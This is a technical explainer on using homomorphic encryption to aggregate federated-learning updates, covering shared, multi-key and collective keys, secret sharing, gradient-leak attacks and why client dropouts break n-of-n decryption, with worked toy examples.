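# Homomorphic encryption for training models on many users' data, and the problem of users who drop out

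## What does it mean to train a model on encrypted data from many users?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold, without gathering the data in one place. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers while they stay encrypted, so whoever runs the computer learns neither the inputs nor the result. In principle, combining the two would let a phone maker improve its keyboard from what millions of people type, or let a group of hospitals train a diagnostic model on all their patients' data, while the central server handles only ciphertexts (encrypted data).

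### Federated learning, round by round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, while working at Google and with phones in mind. A central server runs the training in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps. At the start of each round, the server selects some of the clients available at that moment, where a client is a data owner or a device that acts for one. It sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called weights. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and computes an update, the vector of changes to the weights. The server combines the updates that arrive, then applies the combined change to the shared model.

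In the original algorithm, federated averaging, each client takes many small training steps before sending an update to the server. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending an update after every step, which helps greatly when the clients are phones with slow uplinks. The server then averages the updates, weighting each by the client's share of the examples, so a client with 2% of the examples gets 2% of the weight. The server therefore needs only the weighted sum, not the individual updates.

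The demands a protocol can place on its clients depend heavily on who they are. In the cross-device setting, they are phones or similar devices, drawn from a population of one million to ten billion. Avent and colleagues estimate that a round uses 50 to 5,000 of them, and that training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A phone might take part only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, and 5% or more of the phones in a round fail to finish it. The server cannot contact a particular phone by an identifier, and each phone will probably take part only once in a given training task.

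In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, whose machines are nearly always running. Each organisation has a fixed identity and can keep keys and other records from one round to the next.

### What an update gives away

An update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. But a footnote in their paper describes a case where an update still reveals too much. If the model's input is a tally of the words in a text, training does not change the weights for absent words, so the non-zero entries of the update show exactly which words the user typed.

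A short calculation shows how images leak. A neuron in the first layer of a network computes w·x + b, where x is the input (the pixels), w is a set of weights and b is a constant called the bias. Training requires the gradients for w and b, which are the rates at which the model's error changes as each of them changes. The gradient for w is c·x and the gradient for b is c, so dividing the first by the second gives x, the exact image.

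If the client trained on a batch of several pictures, the division yields a mixture of all the pictures that activated the neuron, so the result is clean only if a single picture did. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) subtract each recovered picture's contribution from the gradient. This leaves more neurons with a contribution from only one picture, and they repeat the process with those. A server that only read an honest client's gradient recovered 94–100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The conditions favoured the attack, though, because the network had two layers and random starting weights, and its first layer connected every pixel to every neuron. The client also sent the gradient of one batch, whereas in federated averaging it would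 send the result of many steps.

Few image models in use today look like that, and realistic ones appear harder to attack. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied a more general attack, in which the server guesses a picture, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one it received. They judged reconstruction improbable against modern classifiers and object detectors, even when the update came from a single picture. This finding doesn't cover algebraic attacks like the division above, or attackers who already have good statistical knowledge of the data. Most of the team works at Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure.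 The national privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose patient information, and the project got no extension.

So how much an update reveals depends on the model, the batch and the attacker, and a data owner can rarely work it out beforehand. It is simpler to keep the server from seeing individual updates. Protocols that show the server only the sum of the updates are called secure aggregation, and homomorphic encryption is one way to build them.

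### Adding numbers without reading them

The schemes now in common use are lattice-based. Their security depends on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. BFV is a good one to learn from. Fan and Vercauteren introduced it in *Somewhat Practical Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2012), adapting an earlier scheme by Zvika Brakerski. BFV works on polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but single numbers are enough to show the idea.

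All arithmetic is modulo a large number q: only the remainder after division by q counts. The secret key is a number s. To make a public key, its owner picks a random a and a small error e, and publishes the pair (−(a·s + e), a). Anyone can now encrypt a message m by picking three more small random numbers u, e1 and e2 and computing

c0 = −(a·s + e)·u + e1 + Δ·m

c1 = a·u + e2

The factor Δ is a scale that lifts the message well above the errors. If messages can take M different values, Δ is q divided by M, rounded down. The pair (c0, c1) is the ciphertext. Whoever knows s computes c0 + c1·s, in which the large random terms a·s·u cancel, and obtains

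c0 + c1·s = Δ·m + v

where v = e1 + e2·s − e·u is a small leftover, the ciphertext noise. Dividing by Δ and rounding to the nearest whole number gives back m, as long as v stays below about half of Δ.

Suppose q = 1,000 and there are ten possible messages, so Δ = 100, and the secret key is s = 17, though numbers this small would not be safe in practice. One client encrypts the message 3 as the pair (298, 412). Since 412 × 17 = 7,004, which is 4 modulo 1,000, the key holder would compute 298 + 4 = 302, which is 100 × 3 plus a noise of 2. Another client encrypts 4 as (264, 655), which decrypts to 399, or 100 × 4 with a noise of −1. The server, which does not know s, adds the pairs component by component modulo 1,000 and gets (562, 67). Since 67 × 17 is 139 modulo 1,000, this sum decrypts to 562 + 139 = 701, which is 100 times the sum of the messages, 7, plus the sum of the noises, 1.

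The same holds for any number of clients. In the worst case, the sum of 1,000 ciphertexts has about 1,000 times the noise of a fresh one, which a designer can accommodate by making q about ten bits longer. The designer must also leave room for the total, because a sum of 10 or more in the toy example would wrap round to 0. Otherwise, addition takes little computation. Real ciphertexts are polynomials, and one with N coefficients carries N numbers, so a model with a million weights needs a few hundred ciphertexts or fewer.

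Multiplication is harder. The product of two ciphertexts has three components instead of two, and to reduce it to two the server needs an extra public key, called an evaluation key, which the owner of s must prepare. The noise also grows much faster. By Fan and Vercauteren's bound, a multiplication can increase it by a factor of roughly 2·M·N² in the worst case, for the usual polynomials and a secret key with coefficients of at most 1. The main limit on a computation in practice is therefore its multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications that must be done in sequence. *HECO* (2022), a work on translating ordinary programs into encrypted ones, also stresses this limit.

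Cryptographers classify the schemes by how much computation they allow on encrypted data. An additive scheme supports only sums; the usual example is the Paillier scheme, which is older than the lattice schemes. A somewhat homomorphic scheme supports additions and a limited number of multiplications before the noise makes decryption fail. *Can Homomorphic Encryption be Practical?*, published in 2011, listed medical, financial and advertising applications for which this is enough. Fully homomorphic encryption supports computations of any length, usually through bootstrapping, in which the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption to produce a new ciphertext of the same message with less noise.

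BFV gives exact results as long as the noise stays under its limit, because rounding then removes all of it. CKKS, the other lattice scheme that matters for machine learning, is approximate. It uses almost the same ciphertexts but skips the rounding, so the toy sum above would come out as 7.01. CKKS suits training because model weights are fractions like 0.0173 and small errors are tolerable. With BFV, a client must first scale its update and round it to whole numbers. However, anyone who sees a decrypted CKKS result also sees a trace of the noise, which under some conditions helps an attacker find the key.

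### Encrypting the updates, or encrypting all of training

"Training on encrypted data" can mean federated learning or outsourced learning, which are quite different. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) distinguish the two in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey).

In the federated design, clients train on their own unencrypted data and encrypt only the update. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes a process in which the clients first set up keys and agree on a starting model. Each client then trains locally, encrypts its update and sends it to the server. The server adds the ciphertexts and returns the encrypted sum, which the clients decrypt and use in the next round. If the clients keep the result to themselves, the server can coordinate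 the entire training without seeing the model after the start.

In the outsourced design, clients encrypt the data itself and upload it once. The server then does all the training on ciphertexts. It runs the encrypted examples through an encrypted model, computes encrypted gradients and uses them to update the encrypted weights. Nobody sees the model until somebody decrypts it at the end.

| | Encrypted updates | Encrypted training |
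|---|---|---|
| What a client sends | An encrypted update in each round it joins | Its encrypted data, once |
| What the server computes | Sums | All of training, including many multiplications in a row |
| Encryption required | Additive is enough | Somewhat or fully homomorphic, with evaluation keys |
| Who sees the model during training | The clients | Nobody |
| When key holders must respond | At the end of every round | At the final decryption, and in some protocols along the way |

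Training with encrypted updates requires little computation from the server, since clients do the difficult mathematics on unencrypted data. It requires a lot of bandwidth, because every client uploads an encrypted vector as long as the model. Clients must also be available in each round, because the round ends with a decryption. A dropout, meaning a client's failure to send a message the protocol expects, can therefore stall any of the several thousand rounds.

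When a model is trained on encrypted data, clients can go offline once they have uploaded their data, as Capano and colleagues note. The drawback is that the server has to manage noise in the encrypted data and use more memory and time. Neural networks depend on functions such as "replace negative numbers by zero", which additions and multiplications can only approximate, and each layer uses up more multiplicative depth. The 22 works in the survey all combine cryptography with statistical privacy protection, but none of those that outsource training uses homomorphic encryption. They use multi-party computation, in which several servers each hold a piece of the data that looks meaningless on its own and compute on the pieces together. This works well as long as the servers do not pool their pieces, but someone with only one untrusted server cannot use it.

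### Who might be listening

Most of this literature assumes an honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) server. Such a server follows the protocol, sending out the correct model and adding what it should, but it keeps every message and tries to learn what it can from them. A malicious server may do anything, such as send clients a doctored model whose gradients expose more of their data, although *TIGER* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, notes that clients who can audit the model may catch this.

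Collusion means that several parties pool what they know. The worrying case in federated learning is a server that colludes with some of its clients, which is easy to arrange because a company that runs the server can also buy phones and enrol them. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of secure aggregation by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, gives the standard requirement for honest-but-curious parties, which cryptographers call aggregator obliviousness. The server may learn only the sum of the users' inputs. If some users give it their secrets, it may learn the sum over the remaining honest users, but nothing more.

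Even a perfect protocol can leak private information in two ways. First, if 99 of 100 clients collude with the server, it can subtract their updates from the total to get the hundredth client's update. Second, the total itself can reveal training data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack by an ordinary client in the training of a language model. A client receives the shared model before and after each round, so it can work out the average gradient and remove its own part. From that average alone, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word, in a test where each client contributed a plain gradient rather than the result of several local steps. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the clients are supposed to receive the result. The usual remedy is differential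 privacy, which adds enough random noise to the sum to obscure any one person's contribution but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Splitting a secret among people who may be absent

Somebody has to be able to decrypt the sum, but if the server holds the key s, it can also decrypt each client's update. If every client holds a copy, a single client colluding with the server is enough to expose everyone's updates. The solution is to divide the key among the clients so that no single client has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method for doing this in 1979.

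Shamir's secret sharing works because two points determine a straight line, but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of four people should be able to recover it from their shares. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only remainders after division by 11 count. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, which passes through the secret at x = 0. Person 1 receives the remainder of f(1) = 12, which is 1. Persons 2, 3 and 4 receive the remainders of 17, 22 and 27, which are 6, 0 and 5.

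Now persons 1 and 3 go offline. Persons 2 and 4 can still trace the line back to x = 0 by doubling person 2's share and subtracting person 4's, which gives 2 × 6 − 5 = 7. If persons 3 and 4 had remained instead, the multipliers would have been 4 and −3, giving 4 × 0 − 3 × 5 = −15, which is also 7 modulo 11. The answer is the same whichever two people remain, although the multipliers change. Person 2 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that would have produced a share of 6, and every slope was equally likely.

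To require t people instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree t − 1, which can be determined from any t points but no fewer. This is t-of-n sharing, where n is the number of holders. An encryption key consists of many numbers, and the dealer shares each one this way. A low t tolerates many absences but lets a small group of colluders rebuild the secret. Setting t equal to n protects the secret unless all the holders collude, but a single absence then makes it unrecoverable.

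That choice is manageable among a dozen hospitals but much harder among phones. Suppose a small round has 50 phones, all of which must help decrypt, and each has an independent 5% chance of dropping out. All 50 will remain until the end in about 8% of rounds, and training a model takes at least 500 rounds. A lower threshold helps within a round, but most phones don't return for another, and their pieces of the key are lost when they leave. Homomorphic encryption protects users from the server only if the key is spread among parties other than the server. In cross-device training, those parties are the users themselves, who can't be relied on to be present for decryption.

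## Whose key should encrypt the data?

Clients can prevent the server from decrypting updates by itself in three ways. They can all share the same secret key, each use their own key, or jointly create one public key whose matching secret key exists only in pieces. The choice determines who can read an individual update, how long the ciphertexts become, and which clients must be online for decryption.

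### One secret key for everyone

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share one key pair. They encrypt with the public key and keep the secret key from the server. Ciphertexts stay at their ordinary size, and any client can decrypt alone. This handles dropouts very well, because the round can finish as long as one client remains.

The arrangement protects clients only from a server that acts alone. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2024), in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, point out its unstated assumption that the server never colludes with anyone who has the key. Zhao (2022), in *Skefl*, explains that the attack is trivial because the server has the ciphertext and the client has the key. In the earlier toy example, the server cannot read the ciphertext (298, 412), but if it forwards the pair to any other client,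 that client can apply the shared key, 17, and recover the message, 3. The client can do the same with every other ciphertext the server has kept, including those from past rounds that used the same key.

This risk grows with the size of the group, because a single client can leak the key however many others are honest. If each of 1,000 clients independently has a 0.1% chance of colluding or having its key stolen, the probability that the key leaks is about 63%. Clients can also exploit a shared key without the server's help. Ma, Naas and colleagues (2022) note in *Privacy-preserving federated learning based on multi-key homomorphic encryption* that curious devices can read one another's updates if they can intercept them.

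Trusting the clients is less risky when they are a few institutions. Hospitals know each other and can sign agreements before training starts, which is why, as Morona-Mínguez and colleagues observe, recent work on such collaborations often treats the clients as fairly trustworthy. A contract can then provide some of the protection that would otherwise have to come from cryptography, but no one can make a meaningful contract with the anonymous users of a million phones.

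Zhao tries to make a shared key safe by never giving the server any one client's complete ciphertext. If up to f clients might collude, each client splits its encrypted update into f + 1 pieces that add up to the original. It keeps one piece and sends the rest to f other clients, and every client combines the pieces it has received before sending anything to the server. This adds a lot of traffic. With 1,000 clients, 499 of whom might collude, each client sends 499 pieces, every one as long as the encrypted update. If a client drops out, the pieces it received from others are also lost, so the scheme gives up the shared key's one major advantage, its tolerance of dropouts.

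### A separate key for each client

Multi-key encryption lets each client generate its own key pair and lets the server compute on ciphertexts under different keys. The idea dates from 2012 and comes from *On-the-Fly Multiparty Computation on the Cloud via Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan, 2014). Users upload encrypted data without knowing who else is in the system or what anyone will compute. Later the server picks some users and a function, and does the whole computation while those users are offline. They come back only to decrypt the result together, and by cooperating they approve the function and the choice of users after the fact.

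The original scheme builds on NTRU, a lattice-based encryption method from the 1990s, and it is compact enough to write down. A client's secret key is a small odd number f. (The real scheme uses polynomials.) Its public key is 2g/f modulo q, where g is another small number and dividing by f means multiplying by its inverse. To encrypt a bit m, the sender picks small random numbers r and e and computes

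c = (2g/f)·r + 2e + m

Multiplying by the secret key removes the fraction:

f·c = 2·g·r + 2·f·e + f·m

Everything on the right is small, so nothing wraps round the modulus. The first two terms are even and f is odd, which means that the result is odd exactly when m is 1. Now suppose the server adds ciphertexts from two clients whose secrets are f1 and f2. Multiplying the sum by both secrets removes both fractions:

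f1·f2·(c1 + c2) = an even number + f1·f2·(m1 + m2)

The joint secret key is the product of the individual keys. Neither client's key can decrypt the result alone, because the other client's fraction remains and looks random. Each additional key multiplies the noise, so the designer must fix in advance how many keys one computation may involve, although the system can have any number of users. If a function squares one client's input, decryption requires the square of that client's key, so the clients would have to know the exact computation to decrypt its result. Evaluation keys solve this by letting the server convert the result so that decryption needs only the first power of each key.

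Decrypting the result requires a final round of interaction with the users. If the server could decrypt results by itself, it could run the function repeatedly with one user's real data and made-up data for everyone else. For a sum, it could replace every other update with zero and read the remaining one. Accepting this leak wouldn't remove the need for interaction, because López-Alt and colleagues proved that decryption without it would give a general method for scrambling programs so that they run without revealing how they work, which earlier research had shown to be impossible.

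#### How the cost grows with the number of keys

The security of the NTRU version depends on an assumption that *Multi-Key FHE from LWE, Revisited* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2016) calls "somewhat nonstandard". Cryptographers moved to a better-studied problem, learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker must solve linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. BFV and CKKS depend on a version of the same problem. But the early LWE-based schemes encrypted each bit as a large ciphertext whose size grew with the square of the number of clients, according to *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

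Multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS, which appeared in 2019, are much leaner. Each client encrypts as usual and sends a pair (c0, c1). The server can add up all the c0 parts, but it has to keep the c1 parts separate, because each one needs a different secret to decrypt it. With three clients, the encrypted sum is

(total of the c0 parts, c1 of client 1, c1 of client 2, c1 of client 3)

For n clients, the combined ciphertext has n + 1 components instead of two, so a sum over 1,000 clients is about 500 times as long as an ordinary ciphertext. This length is tolerable if the server only adds, since each client needs just its own component to help with decryption. Multiplying two such ciphertexts is much more work, because the server must multiply every component of one by every component of the other, which takes about a million products for 1,000 clients. *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from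 Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) gives the same scaling, with ciphertext length proportional to the number of clients and multiplication time proportional to the square of that number.

Recent work addresses both kinds of growth. *Fully-Succinct Multi-Key FHE & Rate-1 Simulatable Threshold Decryption from LWE* (Afshar and Goyal, 2026) describes the first multi-key scheme in which the lengths of ciphertexts, public keys and secret keys don't depend on the number of users. In every previous scheme, ciphertexts grew at least in proportion to the number of users. Decryption takes one round of messages, and each user's contribution is only as long as the decrypted result. The scheme handles computations up to a depth chosen beforehand. The paper presents it as the first evidence that constant-size ciphertexts are possible under standard assumptions,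 but this is still some way from software that a phone could run.

Other work speeds up bootstrapping, which refreshes noisy ciphertexts. *HERDS* (Xiang, Min and colleagues, 2025) removed a factor that typically grows with the number of keys from the amount of computation needed. With 16 keys, its method ran 3.3 and 7.2 times as fast as two leading 2024 schemes on an ordinary processor. *Revisiting Multi-Key Blind Rotation* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returned to NTRU and cut the time for one logic gate on data under two keys, including the refresh, to 26 milliseconds. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes a few thousand such gates, so it still takes a minute or more if the gates run one after another. These gains matter for training on encrypted data, but not for a server that only sums updates, which never needs to bootstrap.

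#### When a client's own share gives it away

For sums, the 2019 design has a more serious problem than length, because the server can recover each client's update without colluding with anyone. To decrypt, each client multiplies its own component by its own secret, adds some noise, and publishes the result, called a decryption share. The server is supposed to add all the shares to the total of the c0 parts, but it also has each client's individual c0 and can add that to the client's share. Suppose 17 is now the private key of one client alone, and that client's ciphertext is again (298, 412). Its share is 412 × 17 plus a little noise, or about 4 modulo 1,000. The server adds 298 and gets about 302, which reveals the client's update.

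Ma and colleagues described this leak in 2022, and Wu and colleagues analysed it in detail in 2025, naming existing federated learning systems that inherit it. The flaw is as much in how people use the scheme as in the scheme itself. López-Alt and colleagues had the users decrypt through a secure joint computation that hides the individual shares, whereas publishing the shares is a shortcut. But that shortcut is what makes the method attractive for federated learning, where it is preferable for clients not to communicate with each other.

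Wu and colleagues fix this leak by having each client add an encrypted random mask to its ciphertext, along with extra components that cancel the mask when everyone's shares are combined. No share then matches a single client's ciphertext. In their federated learning test with CKKS, the masked version used less than twice the running time and traffic of the leaky one. Ma and colleagues instead fix the leak by having the clients encrypt under the sum of their public keys.

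### One public key whose secret nobody holds

*Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) uses a property of lattice-based keys. If several people make key pairs using the same public random number, the sum of their public keys is a valid public key, and its secret key is the sum of their secret keys. They can therefore create a collective public key without anyone calculating its secret key. Mouchet and colleagues adapted the method to BFV and CKKS and released it as open-source software.

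In a toy example, three clients want the sum of their private numbers, 1, 2 and 3. The modulus is 10,000 and the scale is 1,000, so a message of 6 becomes 6,000 plus noise.

**Key generation.** The clients first need a common random number a. They can derive it from a public seed with a standard function, so nobody gets to choose it. Say it is 4,319. Client i then picks a small secret s_i and a small error e_i, and publishes

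b_i = −(a·s_i + e_i)

The secrets are 1, 1 and −1, and the errors are −2, 1 and −1. Modulo 10,000, the three clients publish 5,683, 5,680 and 4,320. Anyone can add these to get 5,683, which forms the collective public key (5683, 4319) together with the shared number a = 4319. The key's secret is s = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The clients must all use the same a so that a·s1 + a·s2 + a·s3 equals a·s. If each used a different random number, the terms would not combine into a multiple of one secret.

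Each client encrypts as in ordinary BFV, but with the collective key instead of a personal one. Client 1 multiplies both halves of the key by a small random number, here 1. It then adds a small error to each half and its scaled message to the first. The first component is 5,683 + 1 + 1,000 = 6,684, and the second is 4,319 − 2 = 4,317. The other clients do the same with their own random numbers.

| Client | Secret | Message | Ciphertext |
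|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (6684, 4317) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | (6316, 5682) |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | (8686, 4322) |

**Summation.** The server adds the pairs component by component modulo 10,000 and gets (c0, c1) = (1686, 4321). The result has two components no matter how many clients take part.

**Decryption.** Someone who knew s would compute c0 + c1·s. Since nobody does, the server sends c1 to all the clients, and each returns a decryption share

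h_i = s_i·c1 + noise

Leaving out the noise, the shares are 4,321, 4,321 and −4,321. The server adds them to c0:

1,686 + 4,321 + 4,321 − 4,321 = 6,007

Dividing by 1,000 and rounding gives 6, the sum of the three messages. The remaining 7 is the noise from the keys and ciphertexts. The method works because s1·c1 + s2·c1 + s3·c1 is the same as s·c1. Each client applied its secret to the c1 of the whole sum, so the server can't use a client's share to decrypt that client's own ciphertext, which it could do in the leaky multi-key design. The server needs shares from all three clients to recover the sum, which makes this n-of-n decryption.

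The example offers no security. A secret is 1, 0 or −1, so anyone can test all three values against client 1's published 5,683. Adding 4,319 times the correct secret, 1, leaves only the small error, 2, while trying 0 and −1 leaves 5,683 and 1,364. The total secret also happens to be 1, so client 1 could decrypt everything with its own secret. In a real scheme, each secret is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. If there are 4,096 coefficients, each 1, 0 or −1, there are 3 to the power of 4,096 possible secrets.

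Even with longer secrets, real shares would need noise. A noiseless share is the secret multiplied by c1, which is public, so the server can divide the share by c1 to obtain the secret. This division almost always works for polynomials too. The amount of noise needed is a significant drawback.

#### What the collective key protects

The collective secret stays hidden as long as one client keeps its piece private. If all the other clients share their secrets with the server, they can remove their own contributions from the last client's ciphertext. Ma and colleagues show that the result is equivalent to an ordinary ciphertext under the last client's personal key, which is as hard to break as any other. But the others could still find that client's update by subtracting their own from the decrypted sum, so Ma and colleagues promise privacy for updates only when at least two clients are honest.

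These guarantees assume that everybody follows the protocol. A client can cheat during key generation by waiting until the others have published their numbers. In the toy example, client 3 could see 5,683 and 5,680 and then announce 2,957 instead of 4,320. The three numbers then add up to 4,320, so the "collective" key is just client 3's personal key. Asharov and colleagues exclude this attack by proving security only against attackers who know the secret behind whatever they publish. To enforce this condition, each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the others that it acted correctly without revealing its secret.

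The server can cheat at decryption. Clients see only a random-looking c1, so they cannot tell where it came from. If the server sent them client 1's 4,317 in place of 4,321, their shares would add up to 4,317. Adding 6,684 would then give 1,001 modulo 10,000, and the server would learn that client 1's message was 1. An honest-but-curious server would not try this. To guard against a malicious one, Asharov and colleagues require the server to prove that the ciphertext it sends out is the correct result of the computation.

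Whoever collects all the shares learns the sum, and this can be someone other than the server. In a variant by Mouchet and colleagues, each client combines its share with a fresh encryption of zero under the intended recipient's public key. Adding the shares produces a new ciphertext that only the recipient can decrypt. A group of hospitals could use this to give the model to a regulator or a research partner without revealing anything to the server that runs the training.

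#### Extra keys for multiplication

Sums need only the collective public key, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues have since shown that averaging does not need even that key. Multiplication also needs an evaluation key, which contains an encrypted form of s². This key is harder to make collectively, because (s1 + s2 + s3)² includes products such as s1·s2, and no client knows both factors.

Asharov and colleagues solved this with a second round of messages. In the first round, the clients publish encryptions of their own secrets in a form that adds up to an encryption of s. In the second, each client multiplies that encryption by its own secret and adds fresh noise. The results add up to an encryption of s·s without revealing any secret. Clients can start encrypting their data after the first round, so they don't have to wait for the second. Mouchet and colleagues later found a way to build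 a less noisy evaluation key, which leaves more room for computation.

The clients do this setup once and can then use the keys for any number of computations by the same group. After that, the server works with ciphertexts of ordinary size at ordinary speed. In one test by Mouchet and colleagues, 8,000 parties privately selected one of their 32-kilobyte inputs in 61.7 seconds, with 1.31 megabytes of communication per party. Ma and colleagues trained a small fall-detection model on ten low-power computers, and it reached 94.28% accuracy, compared with 94.47% without encryption. All ten computers took part in every round.

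### Joining freely or computing cheaply

Papers use the term "multi-key" loosely. Ma and colleagues call their scheme multi-key encryption, although their clients encrypt under one summed public key. *PRoVeFL* (2026) also uses "multi-key FHE" for a collective key, but several aggregation servers hold the pieces of that key rather than the clients. The useful test is whether a client needs anything from the other key holders before it can encrypt.

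| | Shared secret key | Multi-key encryption | Collective public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before encrypting | Every client obtains the same secret key | Each client makes its own key pair | All clients contribute to one public key |
| What the server and one colluding client can read | Every update | Nothing beyond the sum, if masks or a joint computation protect the shares | Nothing beyond the sum, if the shares carry enough noise |
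| Components in an encrypted sum of n updates | 2 | n + 1 in the usual BFV and CKKS versions | 2 |
| Who must help decrypt | Any one client | Every client whose data went in | Every client that helped make the key |

Wu and colleagues argue that multi-key encryption suits federated learning better, because participants change during training and a newcomer can join without any joint setup. Mouchet and colleagues reply, in effect, that a collective key is more efficient whenever the group is known in advance. They also suggest combining the two approaches. A fixed group could train a model under a collective key, and outsiders could later query it with data encrypted under their own keys.

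In cross-device training, the server chooses the group of phones only at the start of each round. The phones could make a new collective key every round, but each would have to deliver one more message before training begins. If a phone helps make the key and then drops out without uploading anything, it is still needed for decryption. Under multi-key encryption, the server simply leaves that phone out of the sum. But most phones that drop out late have already sent their updates. Being able to join without a setup doesn't help with these phones, because once a phone's data is in the encrypted sum, both multi-key and collective decryption need that phone's secret key.

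## What breaks when a user drops out?

Under a collective key, each client must send three messages in a round: its part of the public key, its encrypted update and its decryption share. The other clients can usually continue if one of the first two is missing, but if a decryption share is missing, nobody gets a result.

### Four moments to disappear

In the earlier toy example, three clients with the private numbers 1, 2 and 3 made a collective key by publishing 5,683, 5,680 and 4,320. Suppose client 3 drops out before publishing anything. The server adds the other two numbers and gets 1,363 modulo 10,000, and the pair (1363, 4319) is a valid collective key for clients 1 and 2. The group loses only the time it spent waiting for client 3. But the server can leave a client out this way only until it announces the key. After that, the client's secret is part of the collective secret, even if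 the client drops out.

Dropouts are harder to handle when training on encrypted data, because creating the evaluation key takes two rounds of messages. If a client takes part in the first round but misses the second, the others get an encryption of the wrong product and have to start again without that client.

Suppose client 3 helps make the key but never uploads its number. The server adds the two ciphertexts it has and gets (3000, 9999). All three clients then send decryption shares, which are 9,999, 9,999 and −9,999 if we ignore the noise. The server adds these to 3,000 and gets 12,999, or 2,999 modulo 10,000, which rounds to 3. That is the correct sum for clients 1 and 2, so the missing upload causes no error. The server can still compute an average, too. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's system for training on phones, in which each phone sends its number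 of training examples along with its update. A phone that sends nothing changes neither the sum nor the count the server divides by.

This does require client 3 to come back for the decryption. A phone that was too slow to finish training can do that, but one that has lost its connection will probably miss both steps. The model can also become less accurate if the same kinds of phone keep missing the deadline. In *Papaya*, an account of Meta's training system, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that slow phones tended to hold more training examples. Discarding the slowest updates raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by 53% for clients in the 99th percentile.

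The serious case is a client that uploads and then goes offline. In the original example, the encrypted sum was (1686, 4321), and clients 1 and 2 each had a share of 4,321. Without client 3's share, the server computes

1,686 + 4,321 + 4,321 = 10,328

which is 328 modulo 10,000. Dividing by 1,000 and rounding gives 0 instead of 6. The error is the size of the missing share, and in a real scheme a share can be anywhere in the range of the modulus, so it swamps the whole sum and not just client 3's part of it.

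Removing the absent client's ciphertext doesn't help. Suppose client 2 is missing and the server takes its ciphertext out of the sum, leaving (5370, 8639). The right answer would now be 4, from clients 1 and 3. Their shares are 8,639 and −8,639, which cancel, so the server gets 5,370 and rounds it to 5. Clients 1 and 3 encrypted their numbers under a key that includes client 2's secret, so even their data is unreadable without client 2.

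A client that drops out in the middle of decryption does the same damage, but the server finds out later. Chang and Li (2025) point out in *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* that nobody knows who will take part until the messages arrive, since a phone that loses power can't send a warning. By then other clients may have sent shares that work only for this sum. Chang and Li add that a client may also leave because it decides the result isn't worth the computation and bandwidth, and that an attacker can stop the training by knocking just one client offline.

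If the missing client returns, its late share still works. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) discusses an older homomorphic protocol that takes advantage of this by having clients interact with the server one after another, so they never have to be online together. The server still learns nothing until every client has responded.

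### The odds that everyone stays

If each of n clients independently fails to send its share with probability p, n-of-n decryption succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls quickly as the group grows:

| Clients | 1% dropout | 5% dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

If each client had a 5% chance of dropping out, a group of 100 would need about 170 attempts to complete one round. Google trained a next-word model for its phone keyboard, Gboard, in 3,000 rounds over five days. If every round had taken 170 attempts, the training would have lasted more than two years. For 100 clients to complete 90% of their rounds, each client's dropout rate would have to be about 0.1%.

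The usual remedies for dropouts make this worse or don't apply. Google's server typically selects 130% of the phones it needs and stops once enough have reported. With n-of-n decryption, every phone that helps make the key must stay to decrypt, including the spares. If the server needs 100 phones and selects 130, each with a 5% chance of dropping out, all 130 remain in only 0.13% of rounds. Meta's system can replace a phone that drops out mid-round. The replacement could encrypt an update under the collective public key, but it would not have the lost phone's secret, which decryption requires.

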